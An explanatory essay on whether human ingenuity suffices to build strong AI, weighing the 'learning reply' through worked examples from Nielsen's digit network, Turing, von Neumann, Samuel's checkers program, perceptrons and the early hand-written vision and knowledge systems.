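# Whether human ingenuity is enough to build strong AI, and the argument from learned networks

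## The question, and what a trained network is

Strong AI means a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across intellectual tasks, judged by what it does. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. The philosopher John Searle used the phrase in an older sense, for a machine that really has a mind, but the question here is only whether people can build a machine that performs. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of what follows if machines overtake people, Chalmers (2010) also measured intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argued that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

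Researchers also use "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" for much the same goal. Yampolskiy, in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, objects to using the two terms interchangeably because he thinks humans are not general intelligences. If he is right, matching humans is the lower standard, and it is the one that matters here.

Some people grant that such a machine is possible and still doubt that anyone will manage to build it. Their position, the ingenuity claim, is that strong AI is possible but that humans may never be clever enough to build it. "Possible" concedes a good deal: some arrangement of matter would do the job, and the human brain is presumably an example. "May never" makes the claim easy to hold and hard to refute, since it only asks for a live chance of failure. So the useful question is how large that chance is. Iris van Rooij, a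 computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University, put the gap between the two words bluntly in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*: "principle isn't enough to make it actually doable." (She goes on to call the goal impossible, which is much stronger than the ingenuity claim.)

### Other reasons strong AI might never come

The ingenuity claim is distinct from other kinds of pessimism, such as the view that strong AI is impossible in principle. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could exploit those processes too, if they exist. He thinks the serious objection would be that something nonphysical drives the brain and nobody can copy it,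 but he sees little evidence for that. Someone who holds the ingenuity claim can agree with Chalmers on all these points.

Builders might also know exactly what to make but lack the energy or money to make it. Or a nuclear war, a general loss of interest or an effective ban might stop them. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters", meaning anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising a capacity to create intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as potential defeaters, and later adds resource limits. He admits in a footnote that the line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is blurry, because a severe enough shortage might mean that the capacity never existed.

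The ingenuity claim denies that people have the capacity to build strong AI. On this view, they might still fail even with peace, money, electricity, the will to go on and a thousand years. Chalmers discusses a similar idea, which he calls "failure of takeoff", that human intelligence is not at a point from which it can create something more intelligent than itself. The ingenuity claim goes further and places the limit below human-level intelligence. Chalmers thought the prima facie case went the other way, partly because people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. But he also wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

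### The claim in steps

The clearest short version comes from an unlikely place. In 2014 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI, wanted material for a science fiction story and asked *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* One of the answers runs roughly as follows:

1. Building human-level AI takes sufficiently advanced tools.
2. Building those tools takes sufficiently advanced understanding.
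3. The human brain has "hardware limitations" that keep it from reaching that understanding.
4. Computers do not share those limitations, but people need the understanding first in order to program computers as the tools.

The last step is meant to block the objection that people routinely build machines, such as cranes and calculators, to do what they cannot do themselves. The argument also answers the good question, raised elsewhere in the same thread, of what principle could forbid strong AI while allowing brains and computers, which plainly exist. On this version, no principle forbids strong AI, but human ingenuity is too limited to build it.

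The argument is still only an outline. Nobody in the thread says how much understanding is "sufficient", or gives a reason to think the brain's limit falls below that mark. One contributor objected that people could simulate a million brains and link them up, which would take them past the limits of a single brain. Another asked why linked brains should do so much better than people with email, since the structures that handle memory inside one brain would not stretch across a network of them. A third pointed out that even if genetic engineering made the average person 10% smarter than Einstein, success would not be guaranteed, because nobody can say how hard the problem is until somebody solves it. That uncertainty seems to be what makes the claim hard to refute.

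A simpler version of the argument leaves out the brain's hardware. Most people never make a technological advance, so perhaps some advance A is too hard for any human who will ever live, and perhaps strong AI requires A. This is coherent, but it gives no reason to think that A exists or that strong AI can't be built without it. It also treats an advance as a single step by one person, when much technology came from people who divided a large problem into parts that ordinary specialists could manage.

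### Three ways of not being clever enough

"Not clever enough" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

People may be unable to understand intelligence. One LessWrong contributor argued that because evolution built the brain and is very good at obfuscation, people might copy a brain but could never hope to understand it. Someone replied that biologists have worked out the heart's pacemaker, DNA transcription and honeybee communication, which evolution also built, and that they could run similar experiments on a simulated brain.

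A mind may contain too much detail for people to write down. Suppose researchers understood in outline how a mind works, but the details ran to billions of separate facts and exceptions. No team could finish entering them all, even though they would understand the task.

Or people may be unable to find the design among the alternatives. A working design could be short and easy to understand once someone points it out, yet be one of an astronomical number of candidates. The LessWrong thread includes this version too. Its author suggested that evolution hit on an extraordinarily unlikely combination and that humans cannot find it "for P vs NP reasons". P vs NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

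Two replies in the thread are worth keeping. The first is that people already have a working example, the brain, and copying it is a different task from searching blindly. The second is that a large search space does not by itself make a search slow, because the problem may have structure that a searcher can exploit. For example, a number with n digits has exponentially many possible divisors, but a known method can determine whether it is prime in a time that grows only as a power of n.

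These limits are separate, so an answer to one may not address another. A builder could copy a brain without understanding it, or understand a mind in outline and never finish writing it down. Every later argument over the ingenuity claim bears on at least one of these limits.

The main answer to the claim, the learning reply, is that builders do not need to understand how intelligence works. They can choose an architecture (the arrangement of a network's units and connections) and a training method, and let training find the rest. Learned networks have already replaced hand-written recognition programs in this way, so builders seem unlikely to fail for lack of cleverness.

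The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "prosaic" AGI for a system that could replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about "how intelligence works". Long and Bergal quote him in their collection of arguments for the research group AI Impacts. The collection also includes grounds for doubt, such as that past researchers wrongly predicted that the methods of their own day would reach human level, and that several fields of science took centuries to work out. The argument from learned networks directly counters the limits on understanding and on writing things down. It is weaker against the limit on search, because somebody still has to find the architecture and the training method.

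### Why a written rule for "9" breaks down

Handwritten digits are the standard small example of this. Michael Nielsen uses them in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015). He starts with the obvious rule that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. Anyone can follow that rule, but a computer receives a 28 by 28 grid of brightness values, and none of those 784 numbers is labeled as part of a loop.

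So the programmer has to define a loop in terms of pixels, perhaps as a closed ring of dark pixels around some light ones. But many people leave the ring of a 9 slightly open. If the programmer allows a gap of a few pixels, a 4 with a nearly closed top passes as a 9. The stroke is also hard to define, because it may lean, curl to the left, or start too far in. Each fix needs its own exceptions, and Nielsen writes that the whole approach "seems hopeless".

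People can recognise a 9 perfectly well, but they fail to write down how they do it. Nielsen puts the primary visual cortex at 140 million neurons in each hemisphere, and it is only the first of a series of visual areas. Nearly all the work these areas do is unconscious, so people have no access to the rule they use, if "rule" is even the right word.

### A network with 23,860 adjustable numbers

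A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, and each unit has a bias, a number that makes the unit easier or harder to switch on. To compute its output, a unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds the results and the bias to get a total z, and maps z to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and their values come from training rather than from a programmer.

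Nielsen's network has three layers. The input layer has 784 units, one for each pixel. A middle or "hidden" layer has 30 units, and the output layer has 10, one for each digit. Whichever output unit gives the highest value is the network's answer. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the parameters are easy to count:

- input to hidden layer: 784 × 30 = 23,520 weights, plus 30 biases
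- hidden to output layer: 30 × 10 = 300 weights, plus 10 biases

That comes to 23,860 numbers, which the program first sets at random, so the network is useless before training. Training needs a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct values. Nielsen uses the quadratic cost. For each training image, it squares the differences between the network's ten outputs and the ten correct values (1 for the right digit, 0 for the rest), adds up the squares, and halves the total. The cost is the average of these results over all the images.

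Gradient descent lowers the cost in small steps. For each parameter it works out the slope, which is how fast the cost C would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter the other way:

new w = old w − η × (slope of C with respect to w)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The method depends on the output changing smoothly as the weights change. If units could output only 0 or 1, a tiny change in one weight might do nothing, or might flip a unit and upset the answers on all the other images. With σ, a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, so the slope reliably indicates which way to adjust the weight.

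Chiasson's *Chapter 3 of Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides that follow Nielsen's book, gives numbers for the smallest possible case, one unit with one input. The input is 1 and the correct output is 0. The weight and the bias both start at 2.0, so z = 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, and the output is σ(4) = 0.982, which is far too high. For a single example, the slope of the quadratic cost with respect to the weight is (output − target) × σ′(z) × input, where σ′(z) is the steepness of σ at that point, here 0.0177. The slope is therefore 0.982 × 0.0177 × 1, or about 0.0173. With a learning rate of 0.15, the weight and the bias each fall by 0.0026, from 2.0 to 1.9974. The unit's output is then 0.9819 instead of 0.9820.

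The step goes in the right direction but is very small. The curve of σ is almost flat at z = 4, so a unit whose output is badly wrong there corrects itself slowly. Using the cross-entropy cost function fixes this, because its slope leaves out the factor σ′(z). The same step then takes the weight to about 1.853 and the output to 0.976, a move about 57 times as large. The data and the network are unchanged, but a person had to think of the better cost function, and the learning reply still requires that kind of ingenuity.

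In the full network, Nielsen's program estimates the slopes from ten images at a time and adjusts all 23,860 parameters together. The 50,000 training images give 5,000 updates per pass through the data, and he runs 30 passes. The program has 74 lines, not counting comments, blank lines, the loading of the data and a standard library for linear algebra, so training sets about 322 values for every line that a person wrote. Changing one number in a command enlarges the hidden layer from 30 units to 100 and raises the parameter count to 79,510.

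There are also far too many possible settings for anyone to search by trial and error. Even if each of the 23,860 parameters could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have more than 7,000 digits. Gradient descent follows the slope instead of searching through them all, which took a few minutes on an ordinary 2015 computer.

### What the digit result supports

After one training pass, the network correctly classified 9,129 of 10,000 test images, which were not used in training and came from different writers. Its accuracy peaked at 95.42%, or 9,542 images, but that figure is from the best of three runs and probably overstates the network's accuracy a little. The version with 100 hidden units reached 96.59%, although readers who repeated the experiment told Nielsen that their results varied quite a bit.

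Guessing gets 10% of the digits right. A program that measures only how dark the image is, and picks the digit with the closest average darkness, gets 22.25%. Nielsen reports that other simple ideas get between 20% and 50%, and that more work gets past 50%. He does not compare the network with a serious hand-written recogniser, so the chapter is weaker evidence against hand-written programs than it may seem. The gain comes from learning from data, with or without a network. A support vector machine, another method that learns from examples, got 94.35% with its default settings. After careful tuning it got more than 98.5%, which beats both of these small networks. The record in 2013 was 99.79%, from a much better network.

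Nielsen's moral is "sophisticated algorithm ≤ simple learning algorithm + good training data", and he limits it to "some problems". The formula depends heavily on the data. People wrote those digits, and each image came with its correct answer. The two sides disagree about whether the formula extends from digits to everything a human mind does. The weights come with no explanation, and Nielsen wondered whether people might one day have AI and understand neither it nor the brain. That outcome would defeat the ingenuity claim, since the claim is about building.

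People still had to choose the number of layers and units, the cost function and the learning rate, which training did not set. Nielsen calls choosing them an art, and two of his failures show why. With 100 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.001, the score rose from 1,139 correct to 2,142 over 30 passes. That is a terrible result, but the slow rise suggests trying a larger rate, which leads to a good result. With 30 hidden units and a rate of 100, the score stayed at about 1,000 throughout, no better than guessing. Someone new to the problem could not tell from that output whether the fault lay in the learning rate, the starting values, the amount of data or the whole architecture. If half-right designs for strong AI work half-well, builders can use partial success to improve them, as in the first case. If every design short of the right one performs at chance, builders have no such guidance,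 as in the second case, and the ingenuity claim is most likely to be true.

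## Turing, von Neumann and the first learning machines, 1948 to 1969

The ingenuity claim and the learning reply both go back to the first years of electronic computers. In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann said that people lacked the theory needed to build machines much more complex than existing ones. Two years later Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, estimated how long it would take to program a mind by hand and proposed teaching a machine instead.

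### A billion digits by hand

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set machines the task of playing the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. He expected engineers to deliver adequate hardware, so he thought the main problem was programming.

Turing began by estimating how much storage a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and guessed that most of the capacity held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind opponent. That is half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

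Then he turned to labour. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. The multiplication, which he left to the reader, gives roughly the storage figure:

1,000 digits × 60 people × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

That is 3,000 years of work, which a government could pay for. But Turing's estimate assumed that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and a faster method seemed desirable to him.

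The calculation assumes that the obstacle is the amount of detail in a mind and that all sixty programmers always know what to write. It therefore offers little reassurance to someone who doubts that people can understand intelligence. The result also depends heavily on the storage guess. If the true figure were 10^12 digits, the same team would need 50,000 years.

### Teaching a child machine

Turing's faster method was to program a child's mind and educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the mechanism is small enough, people can program it and teach the machine the rest. He assumed that this would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

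Someone still had to design the child machine, and Turing did not expect to get it right the first time. He proposed building one, teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought the process should be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

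Turing's hope that an experimenter could work faster than evolution is in tension with his remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He did not contradict himself, because the remark was mainly about the later education of a well-tried design. Still, an experimenter who can't see why a machine fails loses much of the advantage over evolution.

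Turing also saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. To compare ways of searching, he asked for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while picking at random with repeats takes about 150 tries on average. Turing nevertheless preferred random search for learning, because he thought a very large number of behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher. He gave no evidence for this, but if he was right, the limit on search is much less serious than it looks.

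Turing also had to design the teaching method. He described a machine in which punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and reward makes them more likely. But he noticed that each signal carries at most about one bit of information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. A teacher giving one signal per second without sleep would need almost 32 years to deliver a billion bits. So Turing wanted a separate channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

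Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference, with definitions and propositions taking up most of its memory. The second kind would also need rules for which inference to try first, because many inferences are valid at every step and most of them don't help.

Turing had worked on the simpler option two years earlier. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he defined an "unorganized machine" and suggested that an infant's cortex is one. Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain* describes the two main kinds. An A-type machine is a randomly connected network of NAND gates, which each take two inputs and output 0 only when both are 1. A B-type machine is an A-type network with three more gates inserted into every connection. These gates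 act as a small memory that changes how the connection behaves, so an outside teacher can reshape the network without rewiring it.

Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates, so some arrangements of a large enough network are useful computers. It was unclear whether teaching could find them. Turing taught one machine until its organisation resembled that of the ACE, a computer he had designed. By 1950 he had also taught a simple child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The learning reply was still a proposal with hardly any results behind it, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

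One of Turing's examples also supports the other side. He had put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a new number. He wanted to show that a system can follow definite laws that no observer discovers. But if nobody can work out so small a program by watching it, people are unlikely to work out the brain's program by watching behaviour. Neuroscientists can also look inside the brain, though, while Turing's imagined observer saw only the computer's answers.

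### Whether a maker must exceed what it makes

One argument for the ingenuity claim does not depend on facts about brains. If A builds B, then A must somehow contain a full description of B and the machinery to read it and carry it out. So A must be more complex than B, and people can only build things simpler than themselves.

Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the printed version of his 1948 lecture, set out this intuition and pointed out that it clashes with plain facts. Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complex organisms from simpler ones. To find where the intuition goes wrong, he imagined machines floating in a reservoir of spare parts, of about a dozen kinds, and described one that copies itself:

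1. Machine A reads an instruction and builds whatever it describes.
2. Machine B makes a copy of any instruction.
3. A controller C has A build the object and B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new object, and releases it.
4. Call the combination of A, B and C machine D, and write an instruction that describes D.
5. Insert that instruction into D. The result, E, builds another D and gives it a copy of the instruction, so it has built another E.

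The construction is not circular, because D is complete before anyone writes its description, and adding the description does not change D. E does not need to contain a description of that description, because E only copies it.

In the same scheme, if the instruction describes D plus some other machine F, the system reproduces itself and also builds F. If the part describing F changes at random, the system can still reproduce, but its offspring build something different. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can probably build only simpler machines, and that above this level they can build their equals or "even construct higher entities". He gave no figure for the threshold and said that nobody had yet clearly formulated the concept of complication.

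This refutes the general principle that a maker must be more complex than what it makes, but it does much less to settle who writes the instruction. Von Neumann said explicitly that a fixed machine A can build something larger than itself only because it receives a correspondingly large instruction. Humans do reproduce their own complexity by having children, but that takes no ingenuity. To build strong AI, they would have to write the instruction or find it through a process such as evolution or training.

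Turing had wondered about a similar threshold for thought. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, in which an incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is small and keeps growing if it is large enough. He thought that most minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to respond as those few do, but he offered the comparison as a suggestion, not as a convincing argument.

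### When the wiring is the shortest description

Von Neumann thought people were unlikely to build much more complex machines without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information", and he called the lack of such a theory an "intellectual inadequacy".

His example was the handling of faults. Living things keep working when parts fail, and repair the damage at leisure. Engineers in 1948 tried to detect every error as soon as it occurred, then stop the machine to find the faulty component. They usually searched by repeatedly dividing the machine into parts, which works only if there is a single fault. Von Neumann attributed this approach to overcaution caused by ignorance. His remark proved a poor forecast, since engineers went on to build machines with billions of components without the complete theory he wanted. But he also gave a deeper reason for doubting that people could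 write down how they see.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts studied networks of simplified neurons. Each neuron has a threshold of 1 or 2, and fires if at least that many of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is. They proved that a finite network of such neurons can carry out any behaviour that somebody can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. So if people could describe everything a mind does, they could in principle wire up a network to do it.

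Von Neumann used triangles to illustrate how hard it is to describe what people recognise. A neatly drawn triangle is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps, or are only patches of shading, and the description grows with every case. Recognising triangles is a small part of seeing that two shapes are alike, which is itself a tiny part of seeing analogies in general. He said nobody could tell whether a full description would take thousands of volumes, millions, or an altogether impractical number.

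He then suggested that the connection pattern of the visual brain might itself be the simplest description of visual analogy. A simple machine's principle is shorter to state than its wiring diagram, but for a very complicated machine, a description in words may be longer and harder to handle than the wiring diagram itself. This would explain why the rule for a handwritten 9 kept needing more exceptions.

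In the discussion afterwards, a Dr Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the condition that people must first put a problem into words. Von Neumann replied that describing the outward functions of the nervous system might take only 10 or 20 years, but he suspected that a network built from such a description would be much larger than the brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. He saw the real problem as finding a network that fits inside a skull. McCulloch said he envied von Neumann his machines because they came with blueprints, whereas psychiatrists had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine".

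Von Neumann conjectured, plausibly but without proof, that the brain's wiring is the shortest description. If he was right, this counts heavily against hand-written programs but little against the learning reply, because a trained network is also a pattern of connections and nobody has to translate it into words. Von Neumann did not draw that conclusion in the lecture. He still wanted a new logical theory, though he expected logic to become more like neurology than neurology like logic.

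### Samuel's checkers program

The first substantial test of whether a program could outperform its author was in checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described a program he had developed at IBM. He distinguished two approaches to machine learning. One was to train a randomly connected network with rewards and punishments, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines. But the networks people could build were tiny compared with those of animals. He chose the other approach, a highly organised program designed to learn only certain things. It was far more efficient, but somebody had to reprogram it for each new task.

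Samuel programmed by hand the rules of checkers, a method for looking several moves ahead, and a formula for scoring the positions at the end of the search. The program worked backwards from those scores to choose its next move, assuming that it would always pick the move with the best score for itself and that its opponent would pick the one with the worst. The scoring formula was a sum of terms, each multiplied by a coefficient that set its importance. Samuel kept the term for having more pieces than the opponent fixed, because it defined the program's goal. He noted that if the sign of this term were reversed, the program would just learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

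He also drew up a list of 38 other terms that might matter. The program used 16 at a time and had to learn which were useful, whether each should count for or against a position, and by how much. After each move, it looked ahead from the new position and compared the resulting score with the one it had given the position a move earlier. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had favoured it; if the new score was lower, it gave them less. This let the program correct itself without anyone telling it which move was right. It moved terms that contributed little to the back of the reserve list and replaced them with others.

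For much of its training the program played against a second version of itself, which kept its formula fixed during a game and copied the learner's formula after the learner won. In an erratic early series of 28 games, the learner won 16 and lost 12. Fairly good amateurs who played the program in the later part of that series called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel then made the learning steadier, and in the first 28 games of a new series the learner won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He also tried having the program just memorise positions. After storing about 53,000, it played the opening well but the middle game poorly, and rated as a better-than-average novice.

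Samuel concluded that after 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer can learn to play better checkers than its programmer. According to readers' notes to a reprint of his paper on the website Fermat's Library, the program lost to him at first but later beat him. The notes give no scores, so it is unclear how much better than him it became.

Later opponents are a better guide to the strength of Samuel's checkers program. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who could check the old games with his own checkers program, Chinook. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, who did not win the Connecticut championship until 1966, though IBM billed him as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. The game was heading for a draw until Nealey blundered badly, and he later failed to punish a blunder by the program. Nealey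 won a rematch by mail with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

So beating Samuel was a modest achievement for the program, but it refutes the idea that a program can play no better than its programmer. The program got its coefficients from playing, so Samuel did not need to know the right values, but he did have to supply the list of terms. He wanted the program to invent its own terms but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He had tried and failed to define some ideas that expert players seemed to use, and he had found some of the other terms more or less by accident. His ingenuity still limited the program, because he had to choose which features of a position it could take into account.

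### The perceptron rule on OR and XOR

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described the perceptron, a network that learns to classify its inputs. Samuel had passed over this approach. Many people at the time still assumed that a programmer must spell out what a machine is to do. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) quoted a remark that people often cannot say on what basis they classify things, but insisted that the researcher must still specify the basis. The article includes a photograph of a man adjusting the random wiring between the light sensors and the next stage of Rosenblatt's Mark 1, a machine meant to learn such classifications from examples.

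In its simplest form a perceptron is a single unit like those in Nielsen's digit network, except that it outputs 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The rule for training it is short. If the output is right, change nothing. If it is wrong, apply

new w = old w + (correct output − actual output) × input

to each weight, and change the bias by the same difference. Unlike gradient descent, the rule does not need a smooth output, because it never uses a slope.

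Take OR, which should give 1 if either input or both are 1. Start with both weights and the bias at 0, and go through the inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The unit makes four mistakes in all:

| Pass | Input | Total | Output | Correct | New w₁, w₂, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
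| 3 | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

From then on it gets all four inputs right. A theorem from the early 1960s guarantees that if some set of weights and bias classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

XOR, or "exclusive or", should give 1 if exactly one input is 1. It differs from OR only on (1,1), but no choice of weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b will produce it. The four inputs require:

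- (0,0) gives 0, so b ≤ 0
- (0,1) gives 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- (1,0) gives 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- (1,1) gives 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. They cannot both be true, so the rule keeps changing the weights forever. On a graph, a single unit corresponds to one straight line between the inputs that get 1 and those that get 0, and no straight line separates the corners (0,1) and (1,0) from the other two. More output units would not help, since each would have to meet the same four conditions.

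A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit computes OR with the weights just found, and another computes AND with both weights at 1 and a bias of −1. The output unit gives the OR unit a weight of 1 and the AND unit a weight of −1, with no bias, so it fires when OR is true and AND is false. The neurons of McCulloch and Pitts could do the same, so researchers in the 1960s knew that layered networks can compute XOR.

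### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied a more capable machine than a single unit. It has fixed detectors, each connected to part of an image, and one trained unit that weights and combines their outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that this machine can tell whether the number of dark pixels is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every pixel. XOR is the case with two pixels. They also proved that if each detector is limited to a fixed number of pixels, the machine cannot decide whether a figure is all in one piece once the image is large enough.

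For such tasks, the fixed detectors would have to solve the hard part of the problem, and somebody would have to design them, just as Samuel had to think up his terms. This was a serious problem for the learning machines of the day, because a machine with one trained layer could still depend mostly on its builder's ingenuity.

The theorems do not cover networks in which training also adjusts the detectors. Minsky and Papert judged that adding more layers would be "sterile", but they called this judgment intuitive and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Nobody had a good way to train the extra layers. The perceptron rule requires a correct answer for each unit it adjusts, and the examples give correct answers only for the output. When the XOR network makes a mistake, the rule cannot be used to determine whether the OR unit, the AND unit or the output unit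 is at fault. Samuel had similar difficulty working out which earlier move was responsible for a good position.

Gradient descent can find the weights in every layer of a network if the units have smooth outputs, because the final error then has a slope with respect to each weight. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method widely known in 1986, 17 years after *Perceptrons*. In the meantime, people knew that layered networks could represent functions like XOR, but most had no practical way to find the weights.

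## Hand-written vision and hand-entered knowledge, 1966 to 2011

Most AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s wrote rules by hand because they had no practical way to train more than one layer of a network. They did this for vision, then for medical diagnosis, and eventually for common sense. Their results over the next four decades are probably the best evidence for the ingenuity claim.

### One summer at MIT

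In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) asked summer workers at an MIT laboratory for "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, then name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. This plan was a bit more modest than the popular story, in which MIT told some students to solve computer vision over the summer.

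The schedule was tight. By the end of July, the system was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that had plain faces and did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it was to move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, batteries and messier backgrounds, and then to tools and cups.

Papert chose the task partly because it could be split into parts, and he divided ten of them among eleven people. One part measured colour and texture. Others found connected regions where those stayed constant, traced the boundary of each region, and cut the boundary into lines and curves. The system could then recognise a cylinder as one smooth convex face next to a face with four edges (line, convex curve, line, concave curve), with opposite edges parallel. A list of rules would match such patterns against the regions in the picture.

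This has the same problem as the rule for a handwritten 9. The printing on a cigarette pack breaks its face into dozens of small regions, and a program can hardly group them into one face unless it already treats the object as a possible pack. Papert saw part of the problem when he wrote that separating objects from background and describing the regions were inseparable tasks in practice. Dividing up the work helps much less when each part depends on the results of the others.

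*1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the vision work in detail, including some from as late as February 1970. Late in 1970, an MIT robot could look at a simple stack of blocks and build a copy, so something like the July goal took about four years. The August goal took more than forty years, since programs could not reliably name cups and tools in ordinary photographs until learned networks took over in the 2010s. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) joked that the plan was still unfinished after 57 summers, which is too harsh, because naming everyday objects was routine by then.

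### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill surveyed artificial intelligence to help Britain's Science Research Council decide what to fund. His survey, reprinted in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, was scathing about robots and general-purpose programs. Lighthill had spent two months on the subject, and McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with it. But Lighthill identified a real obstacle, which he called the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to group the items in a knowledge base grows very rapidly as the base gets larger.

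Suppose a program has to find three facts that together answer a question. If it stores 10 facts, there are 120 possible groups of three to try. There are 161,700 if it stores 100 facts, and about 166 million if it stores 1,000. A hundredfold increase in facts therefore produces over a million times as many combinations.

Faster computers help less than one might hope. If a program has ten options at every step, a computer that runs 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further ahead in the same time.

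Researchers avoided the combinatorial explosion by using heuristics, which Lighthill defined as stored knowledge from human experience with the type of problem being solved. His example of success was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. It worked because its makers had studied that one subject in great detail. He concluded that programs succeeded only when people had put in a lot of knowledge about a particular domain. For the claim that human ingenuity is enough, this means that heuristics make the search manageable but require people to write down far more.

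Lighthill was much less reliable as a forecaster. He described the recognition of handwritten characters as "completely out of reach", but Nielsen's 74-line program now does it for digits. He also ruled out learning, the eventual solution, on the evidence of 1972 computers. He thought it could teach a machine to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary, such as the ten digits. According to Chilton Computing, his report caused a loss of confidence in AI among British academics that lasted almost a decade.

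### Whether skill consists of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought AI had a more basic problem than search. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that human skill does not consist of following rules, even unconscious ones. He and his brother Stuart later used driving as an example. A learner changes gear at the speeds her instructor taught her, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without using a rule. If an interviewer presses him for one, he may repeat the rule he learned as a beginner, and a program that follows it will drive like a beginner.

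Dreyfus also argued that following rules leads to a regress. Every rule applies only in some situations, so a rule-follower needs another rule to recognise those situations, and then a rule for applying that one. He thought people avoid the regress because they already understand the situation they are in. This argument seems weaker than the first, because a computer's regress ends at instructions that the hardware carries out without further rules. The question is then whether a manageable number of rules could cover the situations that come up.

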